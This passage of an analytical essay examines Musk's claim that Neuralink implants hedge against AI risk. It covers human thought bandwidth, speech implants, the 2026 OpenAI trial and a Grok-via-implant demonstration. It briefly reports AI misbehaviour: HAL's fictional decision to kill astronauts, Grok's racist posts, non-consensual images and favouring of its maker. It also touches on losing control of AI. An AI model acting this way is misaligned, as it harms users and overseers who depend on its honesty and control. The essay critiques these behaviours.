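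Musk predicted that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and maybe a megabit "five years from now", mainly because they would have many more electrodes. The record of 10.39 bits per second would have to improve nearly 100,000-fold in less than three years to reach a megabit by August 2029.

Chapman, one of Musk's own engineers, said the core challenge in getting from 8 to 10 bits per second was labelling, and that adding channels wouldn't by itself solve it. To calibrate a decoder, engineers need to know what the person was trying to do, which they can't observe directly in someone who is paralysed. Neuralink had found something similar in monkeys that moved a real mouse. Although it knew exactly what the hand did, a decoder trained to reproduce the hand's movements did worse than one trained on the assumption that the monkey was trying to move straight to the target. Decoders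 work best when trained to predict intentions, so the speed of the link depends partly on how quickly people form them.

### Zheng and Meister's speed limit

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think people form thoughts very slowly. They estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the task.

Their method is to pick a task and count only the differences that matter to it. For a typist, hitting a different key matters, but taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 does not. They then calculate

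I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, which measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It represents mistakes and random variation, and is zero for a flawless performance. Dividing I by the time taken gives the rate.

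The typist example doesn't test Musk's theory, because the typist's fingers might be the limit. Competitions in which people take in information before they have to move are more useful. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. In another contest, people memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 2²²⁶ possibilities. The 2018 record of 12.74 seconds works out at 17.7 bits per second. The champion at memorising strings of ones and zeros reached only 4.9 bits per second.

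If fingers and mouths were the bottleneck, these rates should be far higher than a typist's, but they aren't. The highest figure Zheng and Meister found for perception was 30 to 50 bits per second, for naming objects in drawings shown for half a second. Scientific American gives the usual range as about 5 to 20 bits per second.

The senses gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles this input in parallel, from an "inner" brain, which works on the few bits needed to control behaviour and seems to do one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one by one, though they would gain a great deal from examining several at once. Zheng and Meister can't explain why the inner brain is so slow.

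Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that a rich inner life is waiting to be expressed. A person could think or do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and because each is possible, it feels as if all of them are happening. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he "could just use a telephone".

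*Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, from The Intrinsic Perspective, draws the same conclusion and calls telepathy with machines "a rather useless product". That is fair for healthy people if the estimate is right, but much less fair for someone with ALS who can't speak or use a telephone.

### Replies to the estimate

Some of the replies come from Paradromics, which makes a rival high-speed implant and so has an interest in the answer. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that there is a bottleneck but puts it at less than 50 bits per second, with speech near the top of that range. Whether the figure is 10 or 50 depends largely on how much redundancy one removes from language, and it makes little difference to Musk's argument. An AI communicating at a terabit per second would be 100 billion times as fast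 as a person at 10 bits per second, and 20 billion times as fast as one at 50.

A second reply concerns the hardware. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues for implants that collect a lot of neural data even if people are slow. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the signal for a simple intention is spread across many noisy neurons, so a decoder may need an enormous amount of raw data to recover a few bits reliably. This is a good answer to the joke about the telephone and a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't mean that the person using one could express more than tens of bits per second.

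The more serious objection is that all of Zheng and Meister's evidence comes from people using their bodies. Even the speedcuber has to show what they remember by turning the cube. There might be a faster stream of plans and meanings inside the head that no existing task reveals, and Jiang treats its size as an open question. In reply to a similar objection, Zheng and Meister say that researchers can check what a brain has taken in only by looking at behaviour. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a faster stream.

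Jiang gives a reason to doubt that thought is very fast. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms run at much the same speeds. One explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. If evolution tuned the whole brain to the body's pace, an implant that bypassed the body would still connect to a mind that runs at about that pace.

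Even if the faster stream exists, the implant would still have to separate what a person means from everything else in their head. Jiang notes that a word may be active in the brain as only one of several candidates, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. If a man reads a rude email and thinks of four replies in two seconds, he might regret sending three of them. An implant that sent all four would have very high bandwidth, but to send only the one he wants, if any, it has to wait for him to choose. Musk also has to choose what he means when he compresses a concept into a few syllables, so some of what he regards as the delay in getting a thought out is the time it takes to decide what he thinks.

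### Bostrom on the eyes

Musk usually complains about output, but his AI layer would also have to send information into the brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned the value of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, two years before Neuralink existed. Musk recommended the book in his tweet comparing AI to nuclear weapons, so he had probably come across the argument.

Bostrom observed that nobody needs a cable in their head to use the internet, because the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second and the visual cortex is very well adapted to interpreting them. If engineers sent the brain more data, people wouldn't think or learn much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it.

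Later figures support this, although estimates for each stage vary widely. *The restless brain* reports that about 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, a million leave it through the optic nerves, 10,000 arrive at the part of the visual cortex that receives them, and 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness. Increasing the capacity of the first stage would not increase the amount that reaches awareness.

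Ordinary listening could be somewhat faster. Musk told Fridman that he plays podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, or double if he is paying attention, and that normal speech then sounds painfully slow. Reading is faster still, at 28 to 45 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister note that people who skim at 700 words a minute understand less. These gains are twofold or threefold, far short of the thousandfold increase Musk hoped for.

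Bostrom also doubted that people could send each other whole concepts. Computers can exchange files because they store them in standard formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. A pattern of neural firing that means "justice" in one person's brain would mean nothing in another's. Something would have to translate it into a form both people understood, and language is already such a form. An AI might learn to translate between two particular brains, but the result would be another compressed version of the original thought.

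### Speech implants in 2025 and 2026

Speech implants are the most direct test of whether people communicate faster when they bypass the body. Most read activity in the motor cortex while a person tries to speak, and software turns that activity into words. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who is almost completely paralyzed and talks to his family through a speech implant.

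On 28 October 2026 Neuralink published early results from its own speech trial. A participant with ALS produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, drawing on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The software got 5.8 per cent of the words wrong. These figures come from one person, and Neuralink didn't say what the test consisted of. The trial is to include about six people, mainly to check that the implant is safe.

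The table converts this and some earlier results into bits, at 1 bit per letter and five letters to a word.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Earlier implant decoding attempted speech | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's speech trial, 2026 | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Fast typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
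| Clear narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

No implant appears to have communicated faster than natural speech, and Neuralink's is slightly less than half as fast as a lecturer. It will probably get faster, since nothing in Zheng and Meister's argument rules out an implant that matches a healthy voice, but Musk needs one that is much faster than that.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed, over 20 times the first results from Neuralink's implant. But this was a preclinical test of how much information the device could carry, and nobody was using it to communicate. The result is therefore compatible with a person being able to send only 10 bits per second.

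Decoding inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, would at least spare users the effort of trying to move their mouths. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) showed that inner speech can be read from activity in the motor cortex. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the decoding wasn't yet good enough for conversation, though unpublished trials had gone better.

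Her team also picked up words that participants hadn't meant to share. When participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the computer sometimes detected numbers. Musk had told Urban that nobody could read a person's thought unless that person wanted it read. The counting test suggests that engineers will have to build in that protection, and any step in which the user confirms a thought will slow communication somewhat.

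### Whether a faster link would make people safer

When Fridman asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, Musk called it "an idea that may help" and said he wouldn't claim it was a panacea. This position is much easier to defend than his 2016 claim that widely available implants would solve the control problem, but his tree comparison still makes it look stronger than it is.

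Foresters know a great deal about what trees need without being able to communicate with them, and they use this knowledge both to grow trees and to decide when to cut them down. What happens to a tree depends on what the forester wants, so a tree that could describe its needs a million times faster would be safer only if the forester cared about it. Musk's example assumes this care, because the person looking at the plant already wants to make it happy. A faster link could help an AI that already cared about people to avoid mistakes.

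Even a well-meaning AI may not need the extra bandwidth. Musk told Fridman that a meme conveys a lot in a few words because the listener already has the "idea template". A good assistant can similarly act on "book the usual place" because they know which restaurant, what time and who is coming. As AI systems learn more about their users, each word conveys more, so people can get more done at the same 10 bits per second.

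The instructions that matter most for safety are also very short. Choosing among a million possible plans takes 20 bits, or two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate, and "stop" takes one bit. An operator might need a day to study the evidence before deciding whether to shut down an AI that runs a power grid, and an implant would save only part of the fraction of a second it takes to press the button.

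That saving could occasionally matter, for instance to someone trying to stop a robot arm before it hits a colleague. The benefit is shorter delay more than higher bandwidth. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had faster reactions in mind when he predicted that someone with an implant would beat a professional video gamer within a year or two. But the advantage is tiny against a computer, which Musk pointed out can carry out a trillion instructions in a second. If an implant cut a person's reaction time from 300 milliseconds to 200, the computer would still carry out 200 billion instructions before the person responded.

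Musk offered Fridman another reason for hope, one that hardly involves bandwidth. Asked what use a superintelligence would have for people, he suggested they might be a "source of will", and that a benign AI might try to make the human limbic system happy, as the cortex already does. Hunger is a very simple signal, and it works because the cortex is disposed to act on it. If Musk is right that people could play this part for an AI, the AI's disposition to act on what they want would matter far more than how fast they could communicate it.

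Fridman later asked how Musk's own AI company, xAI, could build a superintelligence without hurting humanity. Musk didn't mention implants. He said the most important thing was "adherence to truth", and that training an AI to lie was asking for trouble. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it, so it decided to kill them and take their bodies there. Truthfulness may not be enough to make an AI safe, but Musk's answer at least addresses what goes on inside the machine. HAL understood the astronaut who asked it to open the pod bay doors, and a faster link between them wouldn't have changed its refusal.

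## Musk's account in 2025 and 2026: AI safety in court, and implants that operate Grok

Musk was talking about his own product when he told Lex Fridman in 2024 that an AI must above all adhere to truth. He had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. Musk had wanted brain implants because he expected other people to build superintelligence, but he was now trying to build it himself. SpaceX has since bought xAI.

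### An AI that finds people interesting

Musk started xAI with a theory of AI safety that does not involve implants. On Fox News in April 2023, he argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched xAI that July, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, and that he would rather make an AI as curious as possible than try to program morality into it.

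This theory is at least about the AI's own goals, which the bandwidth argument never was. But being interested in something is different from caring about it. Biologists who find frogs fascinating keep them in tanks and dissect them. Musk himself gave a better counterexample in 2018, when he warned that people might end up in zoos like other primates. Zoos exist because people find animals interesting. A curious AI might well keep humanity alive and still leave it in the position that Neuralink was supposed to prevent.

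Musk continued to defend the implant after he took up this theory, both to Fridman a year after founding xAI and in court in 2026. The two projects could complement each other, since a safe AI layer needs a trustworthy AI at the other end of the link, and nobody at Neuralink seemed to be working on one.

Musk's rationales for Neuralink and xAI are in some tension. In 2017 he wanted an AI layer that would be an extension of its user's will. The AI he described in 2023 has its own aim, and he expects it to be safe because it will keep that aim whatever anyone wants. If the user wants a quiet life and the AI layer's aim is to learn, one of them has to give way. So xAI looks like a second hedge, and Musk hasn't explained how the two would work in the same brain.

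### Under oath in Oakland

On 28 April 2026 Musk testified in federal court in Oakland, California, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity and sought more than $150 billion in damages. While describing his companies to the jury, he said Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", as Roytburg reported, and called SpaceX "life insurance for life as we know it".

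The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026) has a fuller version, in which Musk told the court that symbiosis between people and AI would make possible an AI "that is better for humanity". His claim that symbiosis would improve the AI itself goes further than his 2019 offer of a chance for people to go along for the ride. He had made a similar claim in 2022, and both are weak because the link doesn't change the AI's training.

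Musk's oath adds little to the evidence of his motive. A witness risks almost nothing by describing his own purposes, because nobody can check them, and Musk's case looked better if the jurors believed he had spent years trying to make AI safe. His earlier statements are stronger evidence, because he had been saying much the same thing since 2016, long before the lawsuit.

The trial was a poor place to test the idea. Before it began, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Musk still kept raising those risks. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that when his own lawyer asked him for the worst case on 30 April, he answered "that AI kills everyone", and the judge then told him to make no more statements of that kind.

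### OpenAI's challenge to his safety record

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged Musk's claim to be the person who cared about the dangers of advanced AI, though he didn't dispute that it might be dangerous. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt implied through hours of questions that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The question was fair, because the best-known account of the meeting, in Isaacson's biography, quotes Musk.

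Savitt also got Musk to agree that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and that xAI, also a for-profit company, has this risk too. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk smiled and asked why it would be a card. The term is an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI publishes such documents and calls them model cards.

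OpenAI's lawyers raised Neuralink in the cross-examination as a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Savitt asked about Musk's competing loyalties when he was on OpenAI's board and had roles at Tesla and Neuralink. Musk had just presented Neuralink as a safety project, but the lawyers treated it as a rival employer of AI researchers.

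The most damaging testimony about Musk's safety record came from former colleagues, who described a February 2018 staff meeting where he explained why he was leaving OpenAI. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, said Musk seemed to want to "race towards AGI" because he feared what someone else would do with it. When Achiam told him this was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that catching up mattered most and that he wouldn't work on safety, because there was no point if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not".

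Both witnesses had reason to make Musk look bad, since Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. But their testimony agrees with Musk's own emails from that year, in which he planned to counter Google through Tesla. The remark about sheep and wolves also makes a serious argument, that careful developers protect nobody if they lose the race. That is a good reason to want a hedge, but Musk used it as a reason to race.

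Altman's testimony bears on the other part of Musk's rationale, the hope of spreading AI's power among billions of people. He said Musk had at one point suggested owning 90 per cent of OpenAI's planned company. Altman also recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but maybe it should pass to his children. Altman is hardly a neutral witness either. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) took the testimony as a sign that no one running an AI company can easily pose as more principled than the others.

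On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the court dismissed the claims as late, it didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody had asked it to decide whether Musk had described Neuralink's purpose truthfully.

### AI as a feature of the product

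The Washington Examiner set Musk's testimony beside Neuralink's website, where the company says it wants to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs" and promises that the interface will unlock human potential "tomorrow". The 2022 version of this mission statement described a generalized input and output platform. The newer wording is warmer, adds patients and hints at healthy customers, but it still doesn't mention any danger from AI.

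In 2025 Neuralink began to write about AI, as something its implant would let people use rather than as a threat. Thirteen of Musk's colleagues had named their hopes for the implant in 2020 without mentioning AI. When Neuralink announced in June 2025 that it had raised $650 million, it said the money would help it reach more patients and develop devices that deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence. Later that month it presented a roadmap that ended in 2028 with several implants in one person, each with more than 25,000 channels, and a first demonstration of integration with AI.

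Dongjin Seo, the co-founder who is now Neuralink's president, described the same prospect in Seoul that September. He expected an otherwise healthy person to have an implant within three or four years. He thought users would be able to talk to an AI model at the speed of thought and hear its answers through ordinary earphones. This design is sensible because it relies on normal hearing, which avoids having to write words into the brain. But it is a long way from an AI layer that feels like part of the person, since users would hear the answers as someone else's voice.

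Most of Musk's public statements about Neuralink in these years concerned patients. In summer 2025 the company had seven users, four with spinal cord injuries and three with ALS, and he said every implant was working "quite well", according to Neurotech Reports. He has also repeatedly promised to restore sight. Joseph O'Doherty, who runs the company's BCI programme, said at a conference that summer that the Blindsight implant had a new 1,680-channel chip for stimulating the visual cortex, and that Neuralink hoped to implant it in a person by 2026.

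Blindsight is the product that comes closest to what Musk's hedge requires, because it would write to the brain. If Neuralink can put a useful picture into the visual cortex, that would be a step towards an AI layer. A picture is much easier to send than a thought, though, because researchers know roughly which part of the visual cortex corresponds to which part of the visual field, while nobody has a similar map for ideas.

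Musk also reportedly said in June 2026 that Neuralink could give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) says the remarks spread on social media and included promises to restore speech, sight and walking. It warns that no public statement confirms the most widely shared line, a comparison with the miracles of Christ. Even if Musk said all of it, he was promising power and healing, and did not repeat his earlier warning that AI could reduce people to the status of house cats.

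### "Hey Neuralink"

On 29 October 2026 Neuralink released a video in which a man with ALS gave Grok commands through his implant. *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, identifies him as Kenneth, the company's 21st participant, who has had the disease for seven years. He is in VOICE, the speech trial whose early results Neuralink had published the day before.

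*Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* (Antipov, 2026) explains how the interface works. Kenneth says "Hey Neuralink" in his head, followed by a task. The N1 implant picks up activity in brain areas that control speech, and a decoder turns it into text. The text goes to a Grok agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer by itself. In the video, the agent takes over the screen and opens YouTube. Antipov stresses that the decoder has learned to recognise only certain intentions to speak or to control a device, so it does not read thoughts freely.

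Neuralink's engineers made most of the new features in a 72-hour session at Kenneth's home, while his family commented. The Grok link is still a prototype. Another feature sends his synthesised voice directly into an iPhone call, and he used it to talk to his wife, whom he had got to know by phone years earlier. He no longer has to switch the decoder on and off, because the software now detects when he is trying to speak.

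Губайловский reports in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* that Neuralink calls the Grok link an early demonstration of how brain interfaces will let people work with AI directly. Vance goes further in his *LIFE* cover story on Noland Arbaugh, writing that while others use chat windows and agents, Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". The Grok demonstration doesn't support that description, because Kenneth used an agent that ran on a computer.

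Kenneth's use of Grok isn't symbiosis by Musk's own standard. Musk told Tim Urban in 2017 that the AI wouldn't be something you offload work to, because it would be you. Kenneth has to call Grok by name, as people do with a phone assistant, then give it a task and watch its progress on the screen. Nothing travels from Grok into his brain. The implant gives him a new way to operate a tool, which is wonderful for someone who can't use his hands or his voice.

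### Where the speed comes from

The demonstration is also evidence against the idea that bandwidth is the main obstacle. According to the article on 凤凰网, someone steering a cursor by thought has to make dozens or hundreds of small movements to finish a task and pay attention throughout. With an agent, the person supplies one sentence and the AI works out the steps, so each thought gets more done without additional electrodes.

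Suppose Kenneth wants to watch a video, and finding it takes 40 clicks. Each click conveys about 10.3 bits on the grid Neuralink uses for testing, so 40 clicks convey 412 bits, which takes about 52 seconds at the 8 bits per second that Arbaugh once reached. If Kenneth instead asks for the video in a 12-word sentence, at 5 bits a word, he conveys only 60 bits. That takes under ten seconds at 75 words a minute, the speed in Neuralink's early results.

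So Kenneth gets the same result from about a seventh of the information, and the saving comes entirely from Grok's ability to work out what he means. Anyone with a keyboard can get the same saving. A healthy person speaking to the same agent at 160 words a minute would finish the request in less than five seconds, faster than Kenneth can with the implant. Musk told Urban that a slow link would leave people behind because the AI would go by itself, but Grok is useful to Kenneth because it carries out his request by itself.

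Instructing an AI agent through an implant also creates a safety problem, because the person approves one sentence and leaves the rest to the AI instead of approving every step, as they would with a cursor. In Neuralink's early results, the decoder got about one word in 17 wrong. Kenneth can correct a wrong word in a draft message before he sends it, but an agent may act on the word before he can correct it. Automatic speech detection removes a button that he found a nuisance, but it also removes the deliberate decision to begin. The opening phrase restores some of that protection, which matters because speech implants in an earlier study sometimes picked up words that people hadn't meant to share.

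The choice of AI is also a concern, because Grok has posted racist messages and made sexual images of people without their consent, as Axios noted during the trial. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, adds that it has praised and favoured Musk to a suspicious degree. Such behaviour may do little harm to someone who only wants to open YouTube, but an AI layer that favoured its maker over its user would defeat the purpose of having one. Musk warned in 2018 about intelligence held by large corporations, yet companies he controls supplied both the implant and the agent in this first public link between a Neuralink device and an AI agent.

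Altman, too, is now backing a company that wants to join people to AI. Merge Labs, which he co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It hopes to reach many neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes threaded into the brain. The company says it aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to maximise human ability, agency and experience, and OpenAI said its investment would help give people a more natural way to use AI. Neuralink now describes its own work in similar terms in its announcements. Altman made an argument closer to Musk's in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that merging was probably the best case for humanity because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, a risk that Merge Labs leaves out of its public case.

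### Losing control within a decade

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that people would probably lose control of AI within a decade. That is a firmer deadline for his hedge than he gave in 2017, when he said only that 20 years was too long.

Neuralink's own projections fall far short of it. Even if the company reached 20,000 operations a year in 2030, a year earlier than it told investors to expect, and stayed at that rate, it would have implanted about 130,000 people by mid-2036, or roughly one person in 60,000 worldwide. Almost all of them would be patients, with devices designed to restore speech, sight or movement.

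A few weeks after the Economist interview, Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Landymore, citing The Information, reports that Musk said AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control one day, and that this was why SpaceX had to build it before anyone else. Landymore thinks this makes no sense, because if nobody can control the AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

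A sensible version of the argument is that parents lose control of their children but still have a lot of influence over what the children care about. If Musk thinks a curious, truthful AI would treat people well after they could no longer command it, he has a reason to want his to come first. But on this view people's safety depends on the AI's character, and a fast link to it is irrelevant. Achiam heard the same argument in 2018, and both then and in 2026 Musk responded to the prospect of dangerous AI by trying to build it sooner.

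### Whether Musk means it

There is good evidence that Musk sincerely founded Neuralink because of AI. He argued for an implant on stage in June 2016, before the company existed, and six months later he was privately telling his Neuralink associates how fast DeepMind was moving. He planned to pay for most of the early work himself. He kept making the argument when people ridiculed him for it.

Musk's decisions are harder to reconcile with his founding rationale for Neuralink. He gave the company a few hours at a time, and none of its known founders or job advertisements had much to do with making an AI loyal to its user. The limited hours could be consistent with a real fear of AI, since people spend little time on insurance even against risks they fear. But someone relying on Neuralink as a hedge would presumably have wanted to know whether it would protect them, and the company has never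 presented any work on keeping the AI on the user's side.

A more cynical reading is that the rationale is a story for recruits and investors. Musk told it at recruiting events, and the company benefits from the idea of merging humans with AI. The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* describes a "runaway hype train" and says the merged minds Musk promised are still further away than Mars. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* notes that Neuralink wants to expand its market beyond patients. Healthy people far outnumber paralysed ones, so investors have good reason to like that prospect.

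But the commercial reading has to explain the fear of AI, and an investor can be excited about superhuman abilities without it. That fear seems to have been a poor sales pitch. Few of the scientists who joined gave it as their reason, and outsiders suspected it put good candidates off. When Neuralink raised $650 million, it offered its backers a closer connection with AI without warning them about AI. The commercial reading therefore hardly explains the speeches of 2016, though it explains the promises of 2025 and 2026 rather well.

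Musk may also have wanted to build brain implants anyway and found the justification afterwards. The dates rule out the simplest version of this, since he gave the reason a month before Neuralink registered. A subtler version is more plausible. He presented the implant as an answer to irrelevance in 2016, to monopoly in 2018, to a shortage of bandwidth for alignment in 2022, and to "AI safety" in court, where he needed to look like a defender of safety. The device stayed much the same while its stated purpose kept changing, as one would expect if he was more attached to the implant than to any particular argument for it.

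That doesn't prove bad faith, because people often collect new arguments for what they already believe. Musk had loved the idea of neural lace since he read Iain M. Banks, and he had feared AI since 2012. He probably believed that neural lace could address the danger from AI, and probably still does. But he seems never to have relied on it. Whenever he thought the danger was close, in 2018 and again in 2026, he put his effort into building AI.
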